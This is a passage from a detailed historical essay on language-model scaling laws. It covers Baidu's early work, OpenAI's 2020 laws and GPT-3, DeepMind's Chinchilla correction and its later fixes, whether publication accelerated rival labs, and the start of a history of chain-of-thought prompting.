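D is the amount of data, N is the number of parameters and c is the error floor. The first term shrinks as the data grows and the second as the network grows, so enlarging only the data or only the network eventually stops helping. After fitting the formula to small networks and datasets, the group could predict the error for considerably larger ones.

Four things still separated this work from what OpenAI did in 2020:

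- **Large transformers.** Baidu's language models were recurrent networks, and Rosenfeld's group used only a small transformer. Baidu had found that a network's design did not affect the exponent, but for language it had compared only recurrent designs. Amodei told Patel that recurrent networks would have had a different slope from transformers, because they have trouble using text from far back in a passage.
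- **A joint law that included compute.** Rosenfeld's formula covered size and data. Hestness and colleagues suggested that their curves might help a company project its compute needs, but they did not fit a formula for it.
- **A rule for dividing a budget.** Baidu's results gave the best size of network for a given dataset, provided that the developer could train it for as long as necessary, but not the best size for a fixed amount of compute.
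- **The will to spend.** The largest network that Baidu reported had 193 million parameters, and GPT-3 had about 900 times as many.

### Whether a near-miss means that discovery was close

Some of these gaps were small, which suggests that researchers were already close to finding the scaling laws. Rosenfeld's group published only four months before OpenAI, and a page of algebra would have turned its formula into a rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and data. For a model trained on one pass through its data, compute C is about 6 × N × D, so a researcher with a fixed budget can replace D with C / (6N) and find the N that gives the lowest error. The best N grows in proportion to C raised to the power α / (α + β). If the two exponents were equal, a developer with ten times as much compute should use about three times as many parameters and three times as much data. Somebody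 would still have had to check the formula on large transformers, but several companies could afford to do that.

Public results can also go unused for years. Baidu's study was available for 25 months before OpenAI's paper came out, and there is no sign that any company, including Baidu, committed to a much larger language model because of it. Baidu's broad test of the idea came 24 years after the Bell Labs paper, although for much of that time chips were too slow and datasets too small for such a test to be worthwhile. The precursors also look more conspicuous now than they did then. In 2017 a reader had no obvious reason to pick the Baidu study out of the thousands of other papers on deep learning.

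These readings conflict less than they seem to, because one is about when someone would have written down the scaling laws and the other is about when someone would have spent a fortune acting on them. The near-misses make a long delay in writing down the laws unlikely and fit Cottier's estimate that another group would have needed about six months. They are much weaker evidence about when the spending would have started. Baidu had found much of the pattern and did not act on it, so a rival that worked out the rest in 2020 might not have acted either without GPT-3 as an example.

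## The 2020 scaling laws paper and GPT-3

OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, described GPT-3 in a paper in May, and in June opened a paid service that let programmers use the model in their own software. Rivals reacted differently to each, and the scaling laws seem to have influenced them least.

### What the formulas predicted

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They found that a network's shape hardly affected its loss. One with six very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

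What mattered was size, data and compute. The loss fell by a power law with each of them, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

| What limits the model | Predicted loss | Effect of ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16 per cent lower | 9,000 times |
| Tokens of data (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20 per cent lower | 1,500 times |
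| Compute in FLOP (C), divided in the best way | (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11 per cent lower | 1 million times |

The bottom row was the most useful to a company. It gave the improvement that a budget would buy, provided that the developer divided the budget well between a larger model and more text. The paper included a rule for doing so:

best N grows as C^0.73, and best D grows as C^0.27

Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With ten times as much compute, the model should grow by a factor of about 5.4 (10^0.73) and the dataset by about 1.9 (10^0.27), to 5.4 billion parameters and 37 billion tokens. The compute formula predicts that the loss will fall from about 2.6 to 2.3, which means that the probability the model typically gives to the correct token rises from about 7 per cent to 10 per cent.

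The rule looks odd beside the table, because extra data lowers the loss faster than extra parameters do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that a larger model gets more out of each token, so it reaches a given loss after reading less text. Kaplan and colleagues captured this in a formula for the progress of a training run, in which S is the number of times the program adjusts the parameters:

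loss = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" expresses a model's loss as the sum of two terms, one that depends on the model's size and one that depends on how long it has trained. The second term has an exponent ten times as large, so it shrinks quickly and further training soon becomes a poor use of compute. It is most efficient to stop when the loss is still about 10 per cent above the level that the model would eventually reach. Researchers usually trained for much longer. By the paper's estimate, they could have reached the same loss with 65 per cent less compute by training a model 2.7 times as large and stopping early.

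DeepMind showed two years later that the rule favoured large models too heavily. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no theory to explain the formulas. They calculated that the laws for data and compute would contradict each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. They also warned that nobody yet knew whether lower loss would make a model better at useful tasks.

### What GPT-3 added

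Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) addressed that uncertainty in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion for the largest, GPT-3. The design was nearly the same as GPT-2's. Following the January paper, they made the models much larger relative to their training data than was usual. The version with about three billion parameters took roughly as much compute to train as Facebook's RoBERTa-Large, which was almost ten times smaller.

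The loss kept close to the predicted line as compute grew by another factor of a hundred. More importantly, GPT-3 could do tasks that nobody had trained it for. Earlier models usually needed further training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. GPT-3 needed only an instruction and, for its best results, up to about a hundred examples in the prompt:

- On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. The best comparable model, which Google had trained specifically for answering questions, managed 60.5 per cent.
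- On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4 per cent, against a previous record of 68.0.
- On Natural Questions, which asks for finer details from Wikipedia, it scored only 29.9 per cent, and the same Google model scored 36.6.

The LAMBADA result matters because other researchers had used the same test that year to argue against scaling. They pointed out that a recent model twice the size of its predecessor had gained only 1.5 percentage points, and concluded that far more hardware and data was "not the path forward". So in the spring of 2020 a research manager could accept every formula in the January paper and still have a defensible reason not to build a giant model. GPT-3 largely removed that reason by showing that a modest fall in loss could be worth millions of dollars, a question the formulas had left open.

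Researchers drew that lesson quickly. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, records that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected performance to keep improving in models much larger than GPT-3. One compared the work to a particle accelerator experiment, which needs many people with different skills.

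### Who reacted, and to which event

It is hard to find a company that changed its plans because of the January paper alone. DeepMind comes closest, but it had begun scaling up its language models earlier, and the idea had come from an OpenAI employee who joined it. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI's safety team for DeepMind, OpenAI's main rival, in October 2019, about three months before the paper came out. The journalist Karen Hao recounts in her book on OpenAI that he brought a memo arguing for larger language models. Irving told Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities that DeepMind started scaling them up soon after he arrived.

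OpenAI tried to keep the May paper from attracting attention by delaying it, writing it in a deliberately dull style and skipping the usual blog post. One employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the delay was one of the things the company could do about the risks of advanced AI, though "it's months, it doesn't really count". The employee also described the wait as nerve-racking, because another group might publish first. The tactic seemed to work for a while. In August, 86 days after the paper appeared, Gwern observed that no other company had announced a model of the same type even a tenth as large.

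Wider public interest came with the paid service. Searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 per cent of their peak for more than six weeks after the paper, then peaked in the third week of July. By then programmers with access were posting demonstrations on Twitter, and the most popular posts showed the model writing working code. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) even gives July 2020, two months after the paper, as the month OpenAI unveiled GPT-3.

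Hao describes what followed inside the other companies:

- **Google.** Researchers were shocked that OpenAI had beaten them with Google's own invention, the transformer. Jeff Dean urged his division to pool its computers and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the plan until ChatGPT alarmed them.
- **DeepMind.** GPT-3 persuaded the laboratory to put more resources into language models. Irving confirmed to Cottier that it added "an organizational push".
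- **Meta.** Researchers asked for the means to build something similar. Their leaders were not interested, so they scraped together computers on their own initiative. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, disliked OpenAI's reliance on scale and expected it to reach its limits soon.
- **China.** Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu took up large models as one more line of research, without dropping other projects.

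According to Hao, researchers understood GPT-3, but most executives did not act on it until ChatGPT. Her account is convincing about the large budgets, but it understates how much happened in the two years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. Several companies spent several million dollars on a research model without reorganising themselves around the idea of scaling.

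### How models like GPT-3 spread

Rethink Priorities published the most detailed study of those two years. Cottier spent about 500 hours on case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts, more than half of whom had worked on large language models. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it predicted text, used all of its parameters for every token, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of what GPT-3 took.

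| Months after the GPT-3 paper | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 | DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model, but kept it secret for another year |
| 12 | Naver, a South Korean company, announced HyperCLOVA, the first publicly known model of this kind after GPT-3 |
| 18 (estimate) | Google surpassed GPT-3 with PaLM, which it announced later |
| 23 | Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3, to approved researchers |

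The replication lag therefore depends on whether one counts a better model or a deliberate copy. The longer figure is also less certain, because OPT-175B scored about 2 per cent worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, which only just met a threshold that Cottier calls somewhat arbitrary. Cottier later accepted that he should probably flag doubts about calling it a successful replication, and said he had missed some evidence while the finished report sat unpublished for a few months. If OPT-175B fell short, an exact match took longer than 23 months.

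Cottier sorted the ways in which groups obtained such models into four kinds:

- **Incremental research**, in which a group changes an existing method slightly and gets a comparable or better model. Nine models arose this way before OPT-175B, among them Gopher, HyperCLOVA and PaLM. Their makers did not widely release the weights of any of them.
- **Replication**, in which a group trains a model of the same design and gets nearly the same performance. Meta succeeded. EleutherAI tried too, but could not get enough chips and stopped at 20 billion parameters.
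- **Open publication**, in which the maker gives others the weights. This began in earnest with OPT-175B.
- **Multiple discovery**, in which two groups arrive at the same result independently. Cottier thinks that this played no significant part.

The shares look different if one counts people instead of models. Incremental research produced nine of the ten successors that Cottier identified up to OPT-175B. But he estimates that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get OPT-175B's weights, far more than had worked on building all the others. After May 2022, open publication therefore gave more people direct access than any other route. The count of models is more relevant to a race between leading companies, because DeepMind and Google built their models from scratch and didn't need anyone else's weights.

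Money was the main obstacle for everyone else. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that compute for the whole project, including experiments and failed attempts, cost $49 million. Meta paid about $1.7 million for the final run of OPT-175B and $6 million in all. Newer chips explain much of the difference, and free software for training large models made the work easier. As far as Cottier could tell, no university, independent group or government laboratory had built such a model by itself.

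Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up the scaling work at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. He could not separate the effects of the paper, the later publicity and rumours that had already reached the laboratories. He warns that many of his estimates could be off by several times and that some are based mainly on intuition. Still, the order in which the companies caught up fits his view that attention mattered as much as access. All of them could read the same papers, but DeepMind, which was already more interested in large language models than Google was, caught up sooner.

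### The charge against Anthropic's founders

People who worried about the dangers of AI wrote much of this research. Four of the ten people who wrote the scaling laws paper, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, were among the seven who founded Anthropic in 2021 with a promise to put safety first. Brown and another founder, Benjamin Mann, are the first two authors listed on the GPT-3 paper.

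An essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, who says the essay is not a balanced analysis, accuses this group of having acted as "moderate accelerationists". The essay makes three main points. First, Amodei and his colleagues scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 faster than anyone else was willing to. Second, they published papers that drew competitors' attention to scaling, when people who wanted more time for safety research had every reason to stay quiet. The essayist reads the opening of the GPT-3 paper as the start of a recipe, and asks of anyone hoping to hold back competitors, "why tell them the way?" Third, their work helped attract investment. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2, and according to Hao the demonstration won him over just enough for Microsoft to go ahead with its $1 billion investment. The essayist guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product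 like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

Other critics worried less about spreading methods than about spreading belief in AI. One forum writer had urged people not to work on AI at all, but gave up that position after ChatGPT came out because there was no secret left to protect.

Amodei had his own safety argument. He told Hao in 2019 that his team hoped to train AI on human feedback, but GPT-1 was too limited for that, so he wanted a language model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. After GPT-2, he argued inside OpenAI that the company should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that it could use its lead over less careful competitors to make its models safe. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually, but Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a project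 using a few dozen chips was still considered large.

This argument may justify building GPT-3, but it does not justify publishing the method, because a company that wants a lead should not tell its rivals how to close it. OpenAI did keep back the weights and the training software, but the papers disclosed the formulas, the settings and the results. The dates also show how much secrecy helped. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, so OpenAI would have had the model before it published the scaling laws. DeepMind's Gopher was ready 14 months after GPT-3. On that timeline, OpenAI held its lead over DeepMind for the seven months that GPT-3 was secret, and lost it seven months after announcing the model. Cottier thinks the GPT-3 paper could have been ready four months sooner, so a good part of the lead came from a delay that an OpenAI employee said did not count.

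### Whether somebody else would have spent the money

The usual reply to the charge is that scaling was inevitable. Language models were growing quickly before GPT-3, as a list in the paper by Brown and colleagues shows:

| Announced | Developer and model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI, GPT-1 | 0.1 billion |
| October 2018 | Google, BERT | 0.3 billion |
| February 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | 1.5 billion |
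| September 2019 | Nvidia, Megatron | 8 billion |
| October 2019 | Google, T5 | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Microsoft, Turing-NLG | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | OpenAI, GPT-3 | 175 billion |

If the largest models had kept growing at their average rate since GPT-1, one would have reached GPT-3's size around November 2020. At the slower rate between Megatron and Turing-NLG, it would have taken until mid-2021. Cottier looked mainly at trends in training compute and concluded that GPT-3 came about 11 months earlier than expected, with a 90 per cent range of five to 17 months. Hardware was also getting cheaper, so each further step would have cost less than it cost OpenAI. Iulia Turc, who had worked on language models at Google, told Cottier that somebody else would inevitably have reached the same scale, but she could not make an educated guess about when.

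These extrapolations assume that somebody would have kept paying for larger models, which Hao disputes. She concludes that even in Silicon Valley, no other company or investor put unqualified sums into scaling until after ChatGPT. She thinks such spending required OpenAI's particular mixture of billionaire backers, unusual beliefs and Sam Altman's talent for raising money. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China would have received $1 billion for a technology without clearly explaining what it would look like and what it was for.

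Gwern had argued over the same point with other forum users in the summer of 2020. One of them thought that Nvidia and Microsoft had built their large models almost in passing, because bigger models were the obvious way to beat competitors, and that such companies would get to GPT-3's scale one paper at a time. In this user's view, OpenAI's conviction had put it ahead by a handful of years at most. Gwern replied that companies often leave obvious improvements unused. Many could have afforded to train large image-recognition networks years before one called AlexNet started the deep learning boom in 2012, but none did. Gwern added that if advanced AI might arrive within a decade or two, a handful of years was a large part of the time remaining.

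Hao and the people who call scaling inevitable are partly talking about different amounts of money. The models in the table cost little enough for a research department to justify them by better test scores, and growth on those budgets would probably have produced something like GPT-3 by 2021 or 2022. Hao's claim is about the billions spent later, and companies wanted evidence of a product before spending that much. Nvidia's and Microsoft's models show that others would have kept building larger models, but not that anyone besides OpenAI would have paid to find out whether people wanted to use them.

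The charge therefore applies more strongly to building and demonstrating GPT-3 than to publishing the formulas. If OpenAI had withheld only the January paper, rivals would have learned its main lesson four months later from the GPT-3 paper, which repeated and extended the power law. If OpenAI had withheld both papers but still sold access to the model, programmers would have posted the same demonstrations in July. Competitors would have had to work out the settings themselves, but DeepMind and Google had the staff to do it. To keep the lesson from them for long, OpenAI would have had to keep GPT-3 itself secret, and even then, Irving's memo had already reached DeepMind.

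## Compute-optimal training and the correction of the first scaling law

The scaling laws of 2020 were wrong about how to divide compute between model size and training text, the question that mattered most to a company with a budget. Under their rule, a developer with more compute should put most of it into a larger model and only a little into more text. OpenAI and its rivals built models this way for two years, until DeepMind published a correction in March 2022.

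### What DeepMind measured

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They used the results to estimate the best division of a compute budget in three ways:

1. **Fixed sizes.** They trained each size of model four times, for different lengths, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
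2. **Fixed compute.** For each of nine budgets, they trained models of many sizes until the budget ran out. A chart of loss against size is then U-shaped, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest have trained on too little text. The bottom of the U marks the best size.
3. **A formula.** They fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs.

The equation had the same form as the one that Jonathan Rosenfeld's group had fitted in 2019:

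loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here 1.69 is the floor, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The three methods gave these answers:

| Method | Best N grows as | Best D grows as | Best size for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sizes | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 67 billion |
| Fixed compute | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 63 billion |
| Formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 40 billion |

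All three methods suggest that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, whereas the 2020 rule had exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for text. The first two methods also imply a rule of thumb of roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens already has the new rule's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. With ten times as much compute, the new rule multiplies both numbers by the square root of ten, giving 3.2 billion parameters and 63 billion tokens. The old rule gave 5.4 billion parameters and 37 billion tokens. Over one tenfold step, this mistake barely raises the loss, from about 2.29 to 2.30, but the gap grows with every further step. At GPT-3's compute budget, the best model has about 53 billion parameters and is trained on a trillion tokens, whereas GPT-3 was three times that size and was trained on less than a third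 of the text.

To test the rule, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to Gopher's 300 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent and Gopher 54.4 per cent. DeepMind had also changed the training algorithm and adjusted the mixture of text, so the new balance of parameters and tokens may not explain all of the improvement. Chinchilla's smaller size also made it much cheaper to run.

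### Why the 2020 fit was wrong

The exponent 0.73 is the slope of a line on a logarithmic chart of best model size against compute. In all the main explanations for the error, the best model for a small budget looked smaller than it really was, which lowered the bottom end of the line and made it too steep.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. Developers usually lower it towards zero over a training run, which noticeably reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues scheduled this decrease over the same length for every run, about 130 billion tokens. Partway through such a run, the loss is higher than it would have been if the run had been planned to end there, so short training looks less effective than it is.

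Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the 2020 experiments and removed the suspected errors one by one. They found three that mattered:

- **Missing compute.** A model's last layer gives a probability to each of about 50,000 possible tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left this calculation out of their totals. It is a tiny share of the work in a large model but a big one in a small model, so small models looked cheaper than they were.
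- **A long warm-up.** Training starts with a very low learning rate, which then rises. In 2020 this warm-up took about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. By the 20-token rule, a model with ten million parameters needs only 200 million tokens in total, so its best run would have ended an eighth of the way through the warm-up.
- **Untuned settings.** Small models need different training settings from large ones, and the 2020 experiments did not tune them for each size.

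After correcting all three, Porian's group got almost exactly DeepMind's result. They got it even with a constant learning rate, so the learning rate schedule, which was DeepMind's explanation, accounts for little of the discrepancy.

In the same year, Pearce and Song examined a difference in how the two laboratories had counted parameters. A language model contains a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, which DeepMind had counted and Kaplan and colleagues had not. In a network with eight layers and lists of 512 numbers, the table is as large as the rest of the model combined. In GPT-3 it is about 0.4 per cent of the model. Pearce and Song applied DeepMind's formula to small models, counting parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had, and got an exponent close to 0.73. Their explanation overlaps with Porian's, because in models like OpenAI's the table and the last layer share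 the same parameters.

### The mistake in the correction

DeepMind's third method had a fault of its own. It recommended 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute, far fewer than the other two. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues tried to find out why, in Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, by reconstructing the data from a chart in DeepMind's paper and fitting the formula again. They got:

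loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

For Gopher's compute, the corrected fit gives about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to the Chinchilla model DeepMind built. The original fitting program had averaged its errors instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. DeepMind had also rounded the published constants, which shifted the answer further. Chinchilla's developers acknowledged the mistake.

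By then other people had relied on the faulty constants. Epoch AI's examples are a study of how the cost of running a model changes its best size, a method for estimating carbon emissions, and the design of a small open model called TeenyTinyLlama.

The 20-token rule has held up fairly well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 per cent, but that this hardly affected the recommended ratio. Other groups, however, have fitted different ratios to their own data. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) attributes such disagreements to each group's choices of equation, training setup and fitting method.

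### The 2026 argument over a "bug"

In June 2026, Weng, a former vice-president of research and safety at OpenAI, reviewed the corrections to the 2020 scaling law. According to *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), DeepTech深科技's summary of her post, she thinks the two laws conflict less than they seem to. In her view, the 2020 law is a fair approximation for the small models that OpenAI measured, but it fails when people extend it to much larger ones.

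Diogo Almeida, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI, was blunter in his blog post *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, which says at the start that the first scaling law was wrong because of a bug. According to 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a Chinese article about the post, OpenAI trained every model on the same number of tokens, and the falling learning rate made each model's progress level off towards the end, as if more text would no longer help. The article adds that OpenAI's paper called its results "largely independent of learning rate schedule", which was true at that fixed length but discouraged readers from looking for the fault. Sander Dieleman, a researcher at DeepMind, shared the post and commented that the bug had probably made the industry waste a great deal of compute on oversized, undertrained models.

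The Chinese article went much further and accused OpenAI of fooling AI researchers around the world. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, a reply to it, points out that Almeida admitted he had missed the problem himself and asked only for a corrective note on the original paper. The article also says that French models learn some grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than English ones, a claim the reply traces to a reader's comment under Almeida's post.

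Almeida is right that the law was wrong and that the paper gave readers too much confidence in it. But Porian's group tested and rejected the learning-rate schedule as the explanation. Weng's account seems too lenient. The errors mattered because the models were small, but they were still errors. OpenAI left out a layer's compute and used a warm-up longer than some models' entire ideal training run, and it could have found both mistakes in 2020.

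### Whether the error cost rivals two years

A table of well-known models shows how far practice moved:

| Announced | Developer and model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Google, T5 | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 91 |
| May 2020 | OpenAI, GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| October 2021 | Nvidia and Microsoft, Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
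| December 2021 | DeepMind, Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| March 2022 | DeepMind, Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| April 2022 | Google, PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| February 2023 | Meta, LLaMA (largest) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| April 2024 | Meta, Llama 3 (smallest) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |

T5 has a somewhat different design, so the comparison is loose. Still, a rival that had never seen the 2020 paper and kept Google's old ratio would have been closer to the right balance than one that followed OpenAI. Publishing the law therefore probably led other laboratories to train their models less efficiently.

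GPT-3's example may have influenced developers more than the 2020 formula did. Gopher and Jurassic-1, a model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, were trained on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, although Gopher's compute budget was well over 1.5 times as large. Developers who used the formula to calculate their own balance between model size and data would probably not have arrived at the same round number, so they seem to have copied GPT-3 instead. High parameter counts also made good headlines, which gave companies a reason to prefer large models regardless of the formula.

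"Two years lost" exaggerates the damage. By Besiroglu's version of the formula, a better-balanced model could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60 per cent of the compute, Gopher's with half and Megatron-Turing NLG's with a third. Ben Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, so OpenAI overspent by about $5 million on it. This is a lot of money for a research department, but it would not have stopped any of these companies. The oversized models were also expensive to run, which may have mattered more to anybody who wanted to sell them.

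OpenAI made the same mistake as its readers, so the error did not obviously help it stay ahead. If anything, the error slowed the whole field a little, which complicates the charge that publishing the scaling laws accelerated AI. The paper gave rivals a reason to spend more on large models, but its guidance on how to spend the money was poor.

Publication also exposed the mistake. DeepMind could compare its measurements with OpenAI's because the exponents were public, and Besiroglu's group could correct DeepMind's formula using data read from a chart. If OpenAI had kept its law secret, its rivals would have avoided the error, but OpenAI would have had to discover it alone.

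### Whether other laboratories already knew

Of DeepMind's rivals, OpenAI is the most likely to have already known the result. For about a year before the paper, it had been adapting its models for paying customers instead of building much larger ones, and it had hinted that GPT-3's successors would not be much bigger. OpenAI might have done this because it had found the error, or because it sold its models' output by the token and wanted to keep its running costs down.

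Almeida's recollections suggest the opposite. According to 新智元, he and many others vaguely sensed that something was off, but he did not find the error even though he worked on this subject at OpenAI. This is evidence that people suspected a problem, not that anyone had corrected the law, though his colleagues may have known things he did not.

Anthropic is another candidate, since several people who wrote the 2020 paper founded it. In December 2021 it described a 52-billion-parameter model trained on about 400 billion tokens. That is roughly eight tokens per parameter, a better balance than GPT-3's but still well short of DeepMind's. Anthropic may have had better measurements, or may just have wanted a model cheap enough to experiment on.

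The evidence that everyone else did not already know the result privately is much stronger. Google announced PaLM about a week after DeepMind's paper, having spent several times Gopher's compute on a model with 1.4 tokens per parameter. Although Google and DeepMind had the same parent company, the result had apparently not reached Google in time to change the plan. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta had also just paid to train models on few tokens per parameter. None of these companies would have had much reason to do this if they had known how to get the same performance for half the money.

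There were public hints too. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that their result contradicted Baidu's 2017 study, which found that the best network size grew more slowly than the dataset. But the Baidu study did not use a fixed compute budget, so the contradiction was easy to dismiss. Nobody published a proper check on large transformers for 26 months. DeepMind's paper was therefore probably news to most of the field, and it had more potential to speed up leading laboratories than a paper that only helped followers catch up.

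### How quickly developers used the rule and then passed it

DeepMind used its result at once, and in April 2022 it announced Flamingo, a system built on Chinchilla that answers questions about images. Meta's LLaMA followed in February 2023, 11 months after the paper. The largest version had almost exactly Chinchilla's proportions, and Meta reported that a version with only 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests. Google measured the law again for PaLM 2, announced in May 2023, and also found that parameters and data should grow together. The largest PaLM 2 model was considerably smaller than PaLM.

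Meta was already departing from the rule with its smaller models. It trained the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on a trillion tokens, about seven times what the rule recommends, and found that the model was still improving. Chinchilla's rule minimizes loss for a given training budget, but a company that serves millions of users also pays every time somebody uses the model. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model saves money for as long as it is in use.

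Suppose a company wants a model as good as one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By Besiroglu's formula, it could get the same loss with 35 billion parameters by training on about 3.6 trillion tokens. The smaller model would take about 30 per cent more compute to train, an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but would save 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on every token it processed for users. The savings would equal the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 25 days at 100 million requests a day of 1,000 tokens each.

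By 2024 Meta had gone much further, training the smallest Llama 3 on 1,875 tokens per parameter. Such long training, along with better data and distillation, has helped much smaller models reach a given level of ability. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* recounts a Tsinghua University team's finding that, among open models, the number of parameters needed for a given ability halved about every three and a half months.

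The balance changes again when a developer runs out of new text. Reusing the same text helps less each time, so the usual formulas, which assume a fresh supply, no longer apply. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) studied how to spend more compute on a fixed dataset and found that the best number of parameters keeps growing. Chinchilla's rule recommends at most 250 billion parameters for five trillion tokens. For a developer with 10²⁹ FLOP, their law recommends about 7,000 times as many, spread over a group of models. That much compute is about 300,000 times what GPT-3 used and far beyond anything they tested, so the exact figure is unreliable. But if they are right that the best number keeps growing, developers with plenty of chips and no new text should again put their extra compute into larger models, as OpenAI recommended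 in 2020 for mistaken reasons.

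## Chain-of-thought prompting and the path to reasoning models

In January 2022, two months before DeepMind corrected the scaling laws, Google researchers published chain-of-thought prompting, a way to get better answers from a language model without further training. Players of a computer game had found nearly the same technique 18 months earlier, but few researchers had taken it up. It later became part of reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 without explaining how it had built them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched OpenAI's model in about four months. This history is evidence of how soon others would have found a published idea on their own, and of how well secrecy protects an unpublished one.

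### How the technique works

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model must work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a similar problem with only the final answer, the model answered 27. When the prompt also showed the working for that similar problem (Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3, the cans hold 6 balls, and 5 plus 6 is 11), the model wrote that 23 minus 20 is 3 and that 3 plus 6 is 9, which is correct.

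A transformer does a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes, so a model that has to answer immediately must solve the whole problem in one pass through its layers. Writing out steps lets it use earlier results in later steps, and each step is easier than the whole problem. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern illustrates the effect of accuracy on each step with a five-step problem. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time solves the problem only 59 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent per step it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Gwern suspects that models don't show their working by default because the people whose writing they imitate seldom do.

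Wei and colleagues tested whether the reasoning steps themselves caused the improvement. When the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which allowed extra calculation but no reasoning, it did about as well as with no steps. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either.

### From a text adventure to a Google paper

AI Dungeon was a text adventure game whose paid version ran on GPT-3. In July 2020, its players and other early users of GPT-3 noticed that the model failed at simple arithmetic but could often do it if a character in the story talked through the problem. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists several threads from the message board 4chan, as well as posts by a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid from 17 July, seven weeks after the GPT-3 paper was published.

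Zachary Robertson described a more elaborate version that year in a forum post, *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*. He got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by having one copy of the model pick out the next number and another keep a running total. He called the idea unoriginal. A reader who tried something similar got increasingly confused answers, so a sceptic could still have attributed the early successes to patience and luck.

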